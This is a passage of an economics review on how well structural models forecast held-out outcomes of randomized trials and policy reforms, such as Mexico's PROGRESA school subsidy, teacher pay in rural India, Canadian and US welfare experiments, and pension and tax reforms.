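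Among all girls aged 12 to 15, the model did well on both counts. It also predicted fairly well what children not in school would do. For example, it predicted that 7.9% of the boys would be in paid work, and 8.8% were. Errors were larger for narrower age groups, at 6 percentage points for girls aged 14 and 15 and 4 points for boys of the same age. The largest errors were for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind, the group deciding whether to go on to secondary school. The model overpredicted their attendance by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys, though these groups contained only 66 girls and 96 boys.

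For boys, forecast attendance is within a point of the actual rate, but two errors offset each other: the model's attendance rate without the subsidy is too low, and its gain from the subsidy is too large. The model estimates that the subsidy raised attendance among boys in the program villages by 12.1 points in 1998, which implies that only 65% would have attended without it. In the control villages, 72.5% did. The model estimates a gain of 11 to 12 points for both girls and boys, while the trial found a gain of 3 to 7 points for boys. If the measured gain is the 3.8-point gap between villages, a forecast of no effect would have been at least as close for boys as any of the three forecasts in the table.

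How much this counts against the model depends on the noise in the trial. Treating each child as an independent draw, the 95% interval for that 3.8-point gap runs from about −4.5 to 12, which includes all three forecasts and zero. The interval for the girls' 7.9-point gap runs from about −1 to 17. Because the lottery assigned villages rather than children, the true intervals are probably wider, and almost any reasonable forecast would have fallen inside them. The landless families in the model are only a small part of the trial. Todd and Wolpin note that in the full sample, which includes families with land, boys gained more than they did here, and about as much as girls. The forecast error for boys may therefore be partly due to chance in a small sample, or a sign that landless families respond differently.

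The published abstract of *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006) states that the model's predictions "track the experimental results." That is a fair description for girls, but for boys the predictions track only attendance and not the response to the subsidy, which is what a policymaker would want the model to predict.

A successful forecast is less convincing if the modelers could have known the trial's results beforehand. Todd had co-written an assessment of the trial's effects in 2000, two years before the first draft of the forecasting paper. Todd and Wolpin left the 1998 program villages out of the estimation, but the test still relies on their not having let those results influence the form of the model. The government also later extended the program to many of the control villages. If those families had expected this, they might have kept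 children in school early, and the trial would have understated the subsidy's effect on schooling. Program staff told Todd and Wolpin that the interviewers took care not to reveal any such plans. The model, which assumes that nobody expected the subsidy, also fitted the control villages about as well in 1998 as in 1997, so Todd and Wolpin found no strong evidence of anticipation.

The one-year forecasts start from each family's actual situation in the survey year. Todd and Wolpin also simulated families from marriage onward to estimate a lifetime gain of about half a year of schooling per child. These simulations are less reliable. Even without the subsidy, they underpredicted attendance among 12-to-15-year-olds by 6 to 10 percentage points. They also predicted that about 20% of girls would finish ninth grade, when nearly 31% of girls aged 16 to 20 in eligible families had done so.

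### Fitting both groups

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago modeled the same program differently in *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010; journal version 2012). Their model treats the choice between school and work at each age from 6 to 17 as a separate decision for each child, unaffected by siblings, and it leaves out births. They fitted the model to the program and control villages together, so neither group was held out to test its predictions.

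Attanasio and colleagues used data from both subsidy and control villages, so they could estimate effects that the control villages alone might not reveal. For example, when children leave work for school, the wages of those who keep working may rise. Attanasio and colleagues could estimate this effect and include it in their simulations. Todd and Wolpin's forecasts assume that wages stay the same, but they also simulated a 25% rise in child wages. It reduced the subsidy's lifetime gain in schooling to 85% of its original size for girls and 69% for boys.

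Attanasio and colleagues could also let a peso of grant affect enrollment differently from a peso of lost wages. They found that the grant had a much stronger effect than an equivalent cut in child wages. If they are right, Todd and Wolpin's key step, which treats the two as interchangeable, is doubtful.

One explanation is that families care about the program itself, apart from the money, because they may enjoy taking part or feel a stigma. Let φ be the value of taking part, in pesos. Parents then choose school if α + ε + φ + b is at least w. If φ is 1,000 pesos, a subsidy of 2,000 would bring 77% of the children who could earn 6,000 into school, instead of the 69% predicted without φ. An analyst with data only from the control villages could not predict this difference, because φ doesn't affect any decision there. Todd and Wolpin (2009), in *Structural Estimation and Policy Evaluation in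 Developing Countries*, acknowledge that wage variation is not sufficient to predict the subsidy's effect if families place such a value on participation. In a welfare program, the analyst can learn about stigma from people who qualify but don't apply. This was not possible with PROGRESA, because every eligible family with a child in school received the money. Measuring φ would therefore take data from both the control villages and the villages offered the subsidy.

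Wolpin disputed in 2013 that the finding requires a direct effect. As Todd and Wolpin's review reports the argument, Attanasio and colleagues did not fully specify the family's choice under its budget, so their model fits the data exactly as well as one with no direct effect at all. A small change to the simple family shows how that can happen. Suppose money is worth more to parents when their child is in school, so that each peso of consumption then counts as 1 + λ pesos. Parents now choose school if

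$$\alpha + \varepsilon + \lambda y + (1+\lambda)\,b \;\ge\; w.$$

With λ = 0.5, one peso of grant offsets 1.5 pesos of lost wages, even though families place no value on the program itself. In this version, λ can be estimated from the control villages, because better-off parents there would send their children to school more often, by an amount that depends on λ. Todd and Wolpin's full model includes interactions of this kind between consumption and both schooling and time at home.

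The holdout test gives some evidence on the dispute. If families had valued the program for its own sake, a model that ignored this would have underpredicted the gain. Todd and Wolpin's forecasts were too small for girls who were behind in school but too large for boys. A single φ for everyone does not explain both errors, and the trial was noisy enough that neither error is strong evidence.

Comparing villages that offered different grants for the same grade would be a better way to separate the two explanations. Families would gain φ in full as soon as they joined, however small the payment, while the effect of the money would grow with the amount. Mexican law, however, did not allow the government to offer eligible families different schedules. Payments did differ by grade and sex, but so do wages and parents' tastes, so those differences do not isolate the effect of the grant's size.

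## Other randomized trials held back as tests

The economist David Wise ran this kind of test in 1985, before Todd and Wolpin made their PROGRESA forecasts. He used a US housing experiment that offered a rent subsidy to a randomly chosen group of families under an income limit. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to the families without the subsidy and used it to forecast the behavior of those who were offered it. Todd and Wolpin know of no earlier study that held out one group of a randomized trial. They don't report how accurate Wise's forecast was.

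The negative income tax experiments of the 1970s, which gave low-income Americans income guarantees and wage subsidies, had already offered economists a good opportunity for holdout tests. Todd and Wolpin found a vast literature on these experiments but no such test. Researchers instead compared experimental and non-experimental estimates, and a 1987 summary by Burtless concluded that the non-experimental data implied a somewhat stronger response of working hours to the tax rate.

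### What a control group cannot reveal

Control data can't reveal whether people dislike claiming a benefit, for instance out of shame, just as they couldn't reveal any value that PROGRESA families placed on taking part. Suppose a program pays 400 dollars a month to unmarried mothers who don't work. A mother who could earn 1,000 dollars a month and values her time at home at 700 works without the program. The benefit raises the value of staying home to 1,100, so a model fitted to women without the program predicts that she will quit. But if claiming feels as bad to her as losing 300 dollars a month, staying home is worth only 800, and she keeps working.

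Even data on eligible mothers who don't claim can leave the size of this cost uncertain. Suppose 69% of those who would stay home in any case claim the 400 dollars. If the cost of claiming is normally distributed, a mean of 300 dollars with a standard deviation of 200 fits that figure, but so does a mean of 350 with a standard deviation of 100. For a benefit of 200 dollars, the first distribution predicts that 31% of these mothers will claim, and the second predicts 7%. An analyst can choose between them if larger families receive 500 dollars and have the same distribution of claiming costs, because the first then predicts that 84% will claim and the second predicts 93%.

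Todd and Wolpin therefore note the option of fitting the model to the treatment group and holding out the controls. The analyst forecasts the controls' behavior by removing the benefit, which also removes the disutility of claiming it. Comparing the forecast with the controls' actual behavior tests the rest of the model, but tests the estimated disutility only indirectly. That estimate also depends on accurate records, because if a survey wrongly lists a mother as eligible, she looks like someone too ashamed to claim.

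Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) formalized the argument that holding out data limits data mining. They imagined a policymaker who hires two modelers and rewards them for fit. In their numerical example, the policymaker faced the least risk when she held back half the sample and gave the modelers either the treatment group or the control group.

### Teacher pay in rural India

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) fitted its model to the treatment group. Seva Mandir, an Indian NGO, ran village schools whose teachers were often absent. In half of 120 schools, it had the teacher photographed with the students at the start and end of each day with a time-stamping camera. These teachers earned 500 rupees for a month with up to 10 days of attendance, plus 50 rupees for each further day. Control teachers earned 1,000 rupees a month regardless of attendance. Absence was 42% in the control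 schools and 21% in the camera schools.

In the model, a teacher decides each morning whether to go to school or do something else. His pay for going depends on the date and on how many days he has already worked that month. A teacher who has worked only 5 days by the 21st cannot get past 10, so going to school earns him nothing more until the count restarts the next month. Duflo and colleagues found that attendance among teachers in this position rose by 19 percentage points between the last day of one month and the first day of the next. Attendance didn't jump among teachers who had already passed 10 days, which suggests that teachers were responding to the pay.

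Duflo and colleagues forecast the control teachers' attendance by removing the bonus from eight versions of the model, which differ in how they treat the value of a day away from school. The table shows the forecasts in days per month, out of about 22. The last column refers to a pay rule that Seva Mandir introduced later.

| Version of the model | Camera teachers | Control teachers | Camera teachers, new pay rule |
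|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same average value for everyone, unrelated daily shocks | 17.2 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| 2. A separate average value for each teacher | 17.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| 3. Same average value for everyone, shocks that persist | 16.9 | 1.4 | 21.5 |
| 4. Persistent shocks, average value varies by month | 16.3 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| 5. Persistent shocks, two types of teacher | 16.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| 6. Average value varies by month, yesterday's absence matters | 18.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
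| 7. Version 6, fitted only to days around the turn of the month | 17.6 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
| 8. Version 6, plus teachers' test scores and nearby control attendance | 18.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 |
| **Actual attendance** | **17.2** | **12.9** | **17.4** |

All eight versions predict the camera teachers' attendance to within about a day, but their forecasts for the control teachers range from 1.2 to 12.9 days. Version 1 estimates that an average day away is worth 1.564 standard deviations of the daily shock more than an unpaid day at school. Without a bonus, a teacher would then come on Φ(−1.564) = 5.9% of days, or 1.3 days out of 22. This forecast is probably too low because version 1 treats some of the effect of illness as a response to money. A teacher who has been ill for weeks is below 10 days and is also likely to be absent tomorrow, and a model without lasting illness attributes that absence to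 the missing bonus. Adding persistent shocks alone didn't fix the forecast. It improved in version 5, which allows 2.4% of teachers to have a much higher value of staying away, so a large response to the bonus is no longer needed to explain why the others come.

Without the control group, Duflo and colleagues would have had little reason to reject version 1. However, they also used the control group to choose among the versions, so version 5's match at 12.9 days is weaker evidence than a forecast from a single model chosen in advance. The control group isn't a clean holdout test for version 8 either, because that version uses the attendance of nearby control teachers as an input.

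The program also combined the bonus with cameras. If the cameras alone had made teachers come more often, a correct model of the camera schools with the bonus removed would have forecast too much attendance in the control schools. Duflo and colleagues infer from the accurate forecasts that the cameras had little effect of their own. But they chose the model versions that produced those forecasts partly because they matched the control schools, which already assumes that the cameras had no effect. They have better evidence from a later scheme, in which the state government monitored nurses with time stamps and cut their pay for absences. Absences fell by about half while officials enforced the cuts, but returned to the control group's level when officials began to grant exemptions, although the monitoring continued.

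In December 2006, after Duflo and colleagues had estimated their model, Seva Mandir changed the pay rule to 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 for each further day, so the result could not have influenced the model. Average attendance rose from 17.16 days to 17.39. Version 5 forecast 17.8, and versions 6 to 8 forecast 19.3 to 20.2. Duflo and colleagues consider this a good performance, and version 5 is within one standard error, about half a day. But a forecast of no change would have been off by 0.2 days, compared with 0.4 for version 5. Version 5 also forecast a rise of one day from its own figure for the old rule, over four times the actual rise. Duflo and colleagues nevertheless used this version to search for the cheapest pay schedule.

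### Housing vouchers in Boston

A trial with two treatment groups lets an analyst fit a model to one program and forecast the effect of the other. Galiani, Murphy and Pantano (2015), in *Estimating Neighborhood Choice Models*, used the Boston part of Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that gave housing vouchers to poor families by lottery. In Boston, 204 families received counseling and vouchers that, for the first year, they could use only in neighborhoods with less than 10% poverty. Another 172 received vouchers they could use anywhere, without counseling, and 165 received no voucher.

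In the model, a family chooses among 585 neighborhoods according to their characteristics, the rent and the cost of moving, which depends on distance. Galiani and colleagues fitted the model to the control group and the restricted-voucher group, and held out the families with unrestricted vouchers. They included the restricted-voucher group because the lottery changed what those families had to pay in rent, for reasons unrelated to the neighborhoods. With the controls alone, they would have had the same problem as with the kiosk's ice cream prices. Pleasant neighborhoods cost more, so an analyst who can't observe everything that makes them pleasant will underestimate how much families dislike high rents.

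According to Todd and Wolpin, the model reproduced how often the held-out families moved and which kinds of neighborhoods they chose. With 172 families and 585 neighborhoods, the data could only test broad patterns. The extrapolation was also modest, since the model had already been fitted to families with vouchers and only had to forecast what such families would do without the poverty limit. Of the families with unrestricted vouchers, 63% used them, compared with 55% of those with restricted ones. If families are treated as independent draws, the 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from about −2 to 18 points, so a forecast that lifting the limit would not change voucher use would also have fallen inside it.

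### Pregnancy risk in Mozambique

Miller, de Paula and Valente (2020) tested a model on a change in people's beliefs, with no change in prices or incomes. They interviewed 584 women in Mozambique about contraception and asked how likely each thought pregnancy, side effects and other outcomes were. Their model explains each woman's choice of method using these estimates, not the true risks. They fitted it to all the women's answers from before the experiment, then told a randomly chosen group about their actual risk of pregnancy over the next 12 months.

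To forecast the effect, an analyst replaces the woman's estimate of her risk of pregnancy with the correct figure and keeps her preferences fixed. Suppose the value of using contraception is 2 times the perceived risk, minus 1 for cost and inconvenience, and the value of not using it is 0. Under a logit model, a woman who puts her risk at 30% has a 40% probability of using contraception. If she learns that the risk is 50%, the probability rises to 50%. The forecast assumes that she fully believes the message and that it doesn't change how much she minds becoming pregnant.

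Todd and Wolpin report a forecast rise of 4.8 percentage points in stated intention to use contraception among women who had understated their risk, and an actual rise of 4.4. This is one of the closest matches in their review, but some of the closeness must be luck, because a difference of 0.4 points would be about two women even if all 584 had been in the comparison. The match is also only for intentions. Whether a woman then obtains and uses contraception can depend on things that an interview doesn't change, such as her partner's approval, which mattered in the model's other simulations.

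### Tests with only part of the evidence held back

Rodriguez (2023) studied New Hope, a program in Milwaukee that offered low-income adults an income supplement and a child care subsidy for three years if they worked full time. A lottery assigned 678 people to the program and 679 to a control group. Rodriguez estimated his model of parents' working hours and child care choices on data from both groups, but left the measured effects of the program out of the estimation and checked the model against them afterward. This is a weaker test than holding out a group, because data from families already receiving the subsidy helped determine the model's weights. Todd and Wolpin describe the comparison without giving predicted and observed figures. Rodriguez concluded that the child care subsidy explained all of the program's effect on children's skills. The trial doesn't test that conclusion directly,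 because it offered the subsidy and the income supplement together.

Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015) forecast the effects of school payments in Mexico and Ecuador with a much simpler model than Todd and Wolpin's. It leaves out the future, treats siblings separately, and takes the parents' work as given. In their review, Todd and Wolpin call its forecasts reliable when compared with the results of the PROGRESA trial and an Ecuadorian program that paid families 15 dollars a month. If they are right, their own more elaborate model of family life may have added little to forecasts of short-run attendance. The review is inconsistent about whether the simpler model was fitted to the control group, as in its table, or to both groups, as in its text.

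Belzil, Pernaudet and Poinas (2021) measured in two ways how much high school students value financial aid. They used survey answers to estimate a model of college decisions, and the model implied a value for loans and grants. The students then chose between cash and future financial aid in a field experiment. The two sets of values were inconsistent, and differences between populations can't explain this because both came from the same students.

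### An earnings supplement in two Canadian provinces

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project offered long-term welfare recipients an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within 12 months. Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) used a job-search model in which people choose how hard to look for work, and the supplement gives them a reason to look harder. They fitted the model to the control group alone, separately for British Columbia and New Brunswick, then simulated the offer and compared the results with the trial.

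The model's forecast of the rate at which people moved from welfare to work closely matched the trial result in British Columbia but was too high in New Brunswick. Lise and colleagues found that the model could match the New Brunswick data only if job search took more effort there than in British Columbia. When they refitted the model to both groups, the estimates changed for New Brunswick but not for British Columbia.

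This kind of difference may not show up in a control group. Suppose that 3% of welfare recipients in each of two provinces find a job each month, and that a supplement doubles the gain from having a job for those offered it. If extra effort is easy in one province, the job-finding rate there might rise in proportion to the gain, to 6%. If each additional hour of searching is harder than the last in the other province, the rate there might rise only with the square root of the gain, to about 4.2%. Both control groups would still find jobs at a rate of 3% a month, because their gain from a job never changed.

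The trial also tested the model's assumptions about what happens after people find work. Treated people earned about the same per hour as the controls but worked longer hours, and Lise and colleagues describe the evidence for the model's fixed working hours as mixed. Todd and Wolpin report support for a constant rate of job loss, since the two groups kept their jobs for similar lengths of time. But Lise and colleagues write in their abstract that the experiment is inconsistent with a constant rate, although it supports the assumption that job losses are outside workers' control. Both findings could be true if the supplement didn't affect job losses but the rate varied with time in the job.

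### Welfare rules in Minnesota and Vermont

In the mid-1990s, Minnesota and Vermont ran trials of more generous welfare rules for people who worked. Under the old rules, which still applied to the control groups, a family lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar earned. The new rules reduced the loss to 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. Choi (2018) fitted six versions of a model of work and welfare to the Minnesota control group, then forecast the effects of the new rules in both states. He could estimate the stigma of claiming from the control group because some people eligible for the old program didn't claim.

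Theory alone doesn't determine whether the new rules would increase or decrease work. With a benefit of 500 dollars a month and a wage of 6 dollars an hour, someone on welfare under the old rules gained nothing from her first 83 hours of work each month. Under Minnesota's new rules, she would keep 2.28 dollars of each hour's pay, so she might start working. But a woman already working 100 hours a month, who earned 600 dollars and received no benefit, would now qualify for 128 dollars. She might work less, because she would have more income and cutting an hour would lower it by only 2.28 dollars instead of 6. The net effect depends on how many people are in each position and how strongly they respond.

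Some of Choi's versions, especially those with a fixed cost of working, fitted the control group's work and welfare choices very well but produced poor forecasts. Todd and Wolpin report that hours of work fell substantially in the Minnesota trial, while the models forecast a small fall or even a rise. In Vermont, the new rules had no effect on welfare participation, but the models forecast an increase. The two trials included 14,170 and 7,691 people, so chance is a less likely explanation for these errors than it was for the small PROGRESA sample of landless families.

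Choi's results suggested that local labor markets may explain why the programs had different effects in different places. Differences in labor markets might account for the error in Vermont, where the forecast also assumed that people's unobserved tastes were the same as in Minnesota, but they can't easily account for the error in Minnesota, where the lottery drew both groups from the same population. The error there must come from the model, or from something the program changed besides the rate at which benefits fell.

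## Tax, welfare and pension reforms as tests

A lottery makes it easier to tell why a forecast was wrong, as it did for Choi's models in Minnesota, but most new policies start without one. When a government raises a benefit for everyone on the same date, an analyst who forecast the effect can only compare what people did before and after.

Suppose a model forecasts that a more generous welfare benefit will cut employment from 80% to 76%, and a year later employment is 79%. The model may have overstated the response by 3 points. Or the forecast response may have been right, and an economic upswing offset most of it. A recession could also make a poor forecast look accurate. The population changes too, and the 25-year-olds in one census may have more schooling than those in the census before. Governments and firms also often act for reasons that affect behavior. A company that pays older staff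 to leave may be short of work, and staff who know this may leave partly for that reason.

Researchers nevertheless use reforms much as they use trials if they can presume, as Todd and Wolpin put it, that the change came from outside the behavior they study. This is easier to believe if the new rules narrowly excluded some people or were soon reversed.

### A one-year pension bonus

In 1982 a Fortune 500 company offered its office staff a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary for retiring that year. Staff over 65 qualified, as did those aged 55 to 65 with pension rights. The bonus was typically largest for people aged 58 to 62 and smallest at 55 and 65. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, fitted three kinds of model to data on which of 993 men left in 1980, all nonmanagerial employees aged 50 or over. They then forecast what share of the 800 still there in 1982 would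 leave at each age.

The firm's ordinary pension already encouraged employees to stay until certain ages and to leave after others. For a man aged 50 with 20 years of service, staying until 55 raised the combined value of his future pension and Social Security from about \$33,000 to \$56,000, a gain of more than a year's pay. After 60, his total compensation for working another year fell to almost nothing. The models use these changes in the reward for working to estimate how men trade money against free time.

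In the option value model, a worker compares each year what he can expect from leaving now with what he can expect from leaving at each later age up to 70, when the firm made everyone retire. He stays if any later age is better. The 50-year-old would get about \$28,000 in benefits by leaving at once, while working until 60 would bring him \$184,000 in wages and benefits, so he stays. The analyst estimates how much the worker discounts the future and how much more a dollar is worth to him when he doesn't have to work for it.

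The dynamic programming model is a dynamic discrete choice model like the commuter's, in which being able to choose later has a value of its own. Suppose that continuing to work next year will be worth either 120 or 80 to a worker, with equal odds, depending on his health, and that retiring then will be worth 100. Under the option value rule he compares the averages, which are both 100, so waiting is worth 100. Under the dynamic programming rule he knows he will pick the better option next year, so waiting is worth the average of 120 and 100, or 110. If retiring today is worth 105, he retires under the option value rule but keeps working under the dynamic programming rule. Economists at first regarded the option value rule as a second-best solution to the dynamic programming problem, as Belloni (2008) recounts in an overview of retirement models. Its defenders replied that most people may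 be unable to do the harder calculation, in which case the simpler rule would describe them better.

The third model is a probit, a statistical formula in which a weighted sum of variables determines the probability of leaving. Lumsdaine and colleagues tried ten sets of variables. One used an option value calculated from assumed preferences, and another added the man's age. Another used his expected wage, his pension and Social Security entitlements, and how much those entitlements would change if he worked one more year.

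Departure rates of men who could get the bonus were typically twice as high in 1982 as in earlier and later years. The table gives the actual rates and the forecasts of two models. The dynamic programming column uses the version with logit-style random terms.

| Age | Actual, 1981 | Actual, 1982 | Option value forecast, 1982 | Dynamic programming forecast, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 13.9% | 10.7% |
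| 56 | 6.6% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 57 | 6.6% | 10.5% | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| 58 | 3.6% | 17.5% | 29.9% | 38.4% |
| 59 | 1.4% | 35.2% | 33.5% | 43.0% |
| 60 | 11.3% | 42.5% | 42.4% | 52.4% |
| 61 | 15.9% | 50.8% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| 62 | 28.1% | 56.6% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| 63 | 27.6% | 65.2% | 44.4% | 69.3% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 71.4% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| 65 | 60.0% | 89.5% | 45.4% | 54.3% |

With every age weighted equally, the option value forecasts were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points and the dynamic programming forecasts by 12.8. A forecast of no change from 1981 would have been off by 22.8. Both models also predicted the size of the surge among men aged 59 to 62 roughly correctly.

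The models did worse at both ends of the age range. Men aged 55 to 57 hardly reacted to the bonus, and the forecast of no change would have missed their departure rates by about 2 points, while each model missed by about 10. At 65, nearly everyone left, but the models predicted that about half would stay. The option value model also underestimated departures at 65 in 1980, the year it was fitted to, when 85% left and the fitted rate was 35%. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this to an "age-65-retirement effect" unrelated to earnings or benefits. Some of the other errors may be due to chance. In 1980 the sample had between 35 and 85 men at each age from 55 to 64, and with 40 men, chance can move a rate of 50% by 15 points either way.

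The study had no control group, but two facts suggest that the bonus caused the surge. Departure rates fell back when the offer ended, which a lasting change in the firm's fortunes wouldn't explain. Men under 55, who could not get the bonus, left at rates of at most 4% in both years, but this comparison is limited because their pensions gave them a large incentive to wait until 55 anyway. Sylvester Schieber, a benefits consultant who published a comment on the study, pointed out that such an offer is also a sign to staff that the firm is not doing well. Part of the surge could then be a response to bad news, which none of the models included.

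### How the ranking changed under the bonus

The statistical formulas fitted the 1980 data as well as the behavioral models did, and some fitted better. Lumsdaine and colleagues compared predicted and actual departures at each age using a chi-square statistic, which is lower when the match is closer.

| Model | Misfit in 1980, the year of the fit | Misfit in 1982, under the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with calculated option value and age | 35.5 | 108.2 |
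| Probit with wage, pension and Social Security | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, logit version | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal version | 40.7 | 25.0 |

In 1980 one of the probits had the lowest misfit of the five models and the option value model had the highest. Under the bonus, that probit's predictions were nearly twice as far off as the option value model's. The five models were also almost level in 1980 on another measure of fit, the likelihood of the men's individual choices, so a personnel manager with more data from that year would have had little more reason to reject the probits.

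Age predicts well who leaves in an ordinary year, but a bonus doesn't change anyone's age, so the probit based on age forecast almost no response. The probit with pension variables greatly overpredicted departures. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute the error to the model's short horizon, since it includes only what a man gains or loses by working one more year. That explanation is plausible, though the probits also differ from the other models in functional form.

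The test did not clearly separate the two behavioral rules. Lumsdaine and colleagues thought the option value model had predicted the bonus year slightly better, although their own statistic favors dynamic programming. They concluded that the extra complexity of dynamic programming did not improve predictions.

The two dynamic programming versions make similar forecasts for the bonus from very different weights. In the logit version, a dollar next year is worth 62 cents today, and a dollar in retirement is worth 1.9 dollars earned at work. In the normal version, these values are 92 cents and 3.0 dollars. The response to the bonus couldn't show which version was right, but their forecasts differed when Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated the removal of Social Security benefits before age 65. The logit version forecast that departures at age 62 would fall from 26.9% to 17.7%, and the normal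 version from 24.1% to 20.5%, a drop less than half as large. The option value model forecast a fall of 4.4 percentage points. No such reform took place, so the data couldn't show which forecast was right. When they refitted the normal version without the firm's pension, as researchers often had to do for lack of data, the forecast drop grew to 21 percentage points.

Schieber also objected that the data record departures rather than retirements, and some of the men surely took other jobs. The analysis leaves out health insurance for early retirees, which can be worth more than the pension. A firm also cares who leaves, and he thought these offers tend to draw out good workers, who can find other jobs, while weak ones stay. The models could therefore forecast the right number of departures and be wrong about who goes. He also doubted that workers compare present values at all. He thought most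 of them look at former colleagues who have retired, and leave when their own situation resembles that of someone living the way they would like to.

### Pension reforms and beliefs

The bonus was a one-off payment that staff could value easily. Changes to pension rules are harder to value because their worth to a worker depends on things he has to guess, such as how long he will live.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of counterfactuals*, De Bresser (2024) tested how well a model of retirement and saving predicted behavior after a Dutch pension reform. In the 1990s, Dutch workers could retire from age 59 with no cut to their yearly pension for starting early. After the rules changed in the early 2000s, the yearly amount depended on the starting age. De Bresser fitted the model to the 1990s data, then compared its forecasts with data from 2006 to 2016. He did this under three assumptions about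 how long people expect to live, based on official life tables, the average of people's survey answers, and each person's own answers.

A simplified example shows why the assumption can matter only after the reform. Under the old rules, a worker gets a pension of 20,000 euros a year from whenever he retires. Working one more year costs him a year of pension and changes nothing afterward, so his life expectancy doesn't affect when he should retire. Under the new rules, each year of delay adds 1,400 euros a year for life. Waiting a year brings him 14,000 euros if he expects to live another 10 years after retiring, and 35,000 if he expects 25. An analyst can't tell from 1990s data whether he values leisure highly and expects a long life or values it less and expects a short one, but these two types of worker should react differently to the reform.

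De Bresser found that individual expectations improved the forecasts. Different combinations of preferences and expectations can appear equivalent under one set of rules but lead to different counterfactual predictions, and he addressed this by asking people what they expected. Because the test covers such a long period, the workers of 2006 to 2016 belonged to different cohorts and lived through a financial crisis, so errors in the forecasts may not come from the model of preferences.

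People can also misjudge the rules. Survey respondents in *Life-Cycle Responses to Pension Reform* (Blesch and Veltri, 2025) were unsure how the statutory retirement age would change, and they strongly overestimated the penalty for retiring before it. Blesch and Veltri built both beliefs into a life-cycle model, a structural model that follows work, saving and retirement over many years.

Suppose the true penalty is 4% of the pension for each year of early retirement, but workers believe it is 8%. An analyst who assumes workers know the rules sees them turn down early retirement on favorable terms and concludes that they like working. If the government then raises the true penalty to 8%, the analyst's model predicts that workers will retire later, but those who already believed the penalty was 8% have no reason to change their plans. The forecast fails because the analyst was wrong about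 workers' beliefs, even though their preferences stayed the same, as the policy-invariance assumption requires.

### Quebec's higher benefits for the under-30s

In 1989, Quebec stopped paying single welfare recipients under 30 much less than older ones, which raised the younger group's monthly benefit from \$185 to \$507. Hansen and Liu (2012), in *Estimating Labor Supply Responses and Welfare Participation* (journal version 2015), used this reform to test a model of work and welfare. They fitted it to 1,034 single, childless men aged 20 to 39 with at most a high school diploma, from the 1986 census, which recorded 1985 income. In the model, each man chooses among seven levels of yearly working hours, with or without welfare, and claiming welfare has a stigma cost. To forecast the reform's effects, they gave men under 30 the higher benefit and held preferences fixed.

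The benchmark is a regression discontinuity estimate, which exploits a sharp cutoff in the rules. Under the old rules, a man's benefit jumped when he turned 30, while his health, skills and family life changed only gradually around that age, so a sudden drop in employment at 30 is probably due to the benefit. The table compares this estimate with the forecasts of six versions of the model. The versions with several types of men allow for unobserved differences in taste.

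| Version of the model | Misfit of working hours, 1985 | Change in employment (points) | Change in welfare use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type, no fixed cost of working | 287.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| One type, with fixed cost | 74.5 | −9.0 | +10.0 |
| Two types, with fixed cost | 25.1 | −7.5 | +7.2 |
| Three types, with fixed cost | 16.4 | −5.1 | +4.7 |
| Four types, with fixed cost | 9.3 | −4.2 | +3.9 |
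| Five types, with fixed cost | 61.1 | −3.9 | +3.8 |
| **Regression discontinuity** | | **−4.1** | **+1.3** |

Hansen and Liu chose the version with four types, and its employment forecast is almost identical to the regression discontinuity estimate. This match is weaker evidence than it appears. The estimate has a standard error of 7.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −18 to +10, which includes zero and every forecast in the table. Hansen and Liu also used agreement with the estimate as one of their three criteria for choosing a version, though the four-type version also did best on the other two, which concern fit to the 1985 data.

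The benchmark for the forecast came from the same men, observed four years before the reform. The data included men over 30 who already had the higher benefit, so the model only had to predict how younger men would behave under the rules that older men faced. This tests whether a model built on assumptions about utility can reproduce a simpler comparison within its own data. It provides little evidence on whether preferences stay stable over time.

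A more informative comparison is with a 2008 study in which Thomas Lemieux and Kevin Milligan applied a regression discontinuity design to larger census files. They estimated that among men who had dropped out of high school, employment fell by 3.8 to 5.6 percentage points and welfare use rose by 3.3 to 4.1. Hansen and Liu's model forecast changes of 5.0 and 4.5 points, close to both estimates.

They also forecast working hours in 1990, after the reform, by applying the 1985 preferences to men in the 1991 census under the 1990 tax and benefit rules. The model predicted that 19.0% of them would be out of work, and the actual share was 16.1%. The share in 1985 was 21.5%, so the model missed by 2.9 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 5.4. Joblessness fell even though the reform had made welfare far more attractive to the young. The tax system, the economy and the men themselves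 had also changed in those five years, so these totals do not isolate the reform's effect.

Choi's similar model fitted its own data but failed in the Minnesota and Vermont trials. Hansen and Liu thought it failed because it left out child care costs, which matter for single mothers, and tightly restricted unobserved differences in taste. They expected a richer model to do better, and warned that their own might not work for groups other than single men.

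### A Norwegian tax cut

Finance ministries and statistical offices use microsimulation, which applies tax rules to records of individual households, to estimate what a reform would cost. They often add a labor supply model much like Hansen and Liu's to account for changes in how much people work. Norwegian policymakers use one such system, LOTTE. *Validation of the discrete choice labor supply model* (Thoresen and Vattø 2015) tested a labor supply model of this kind on a 2006 reform that cut the top marginal tax rate from 55.3% to 47.8%, so that workers in the top bracket kept about 52 øre of each additional krone instead of 45.

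They fitted the model to wage earners in 2004 and simulated the new tax rates. For comparison, they followed actual workers from 2000 to 2008 and estimated how much faster hours grew for those whose taxes fell more. They ran the same kind of regression on the simulated workers so the results would be comparable. Each regression gives an elasticity, the percentage change in hours when the share of additional income that a worker keeps rises by 1%.

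| Group | Forecast from the model | Estimate from actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single women | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| Single men | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| Women in couples | 0.026 | 0.051 |
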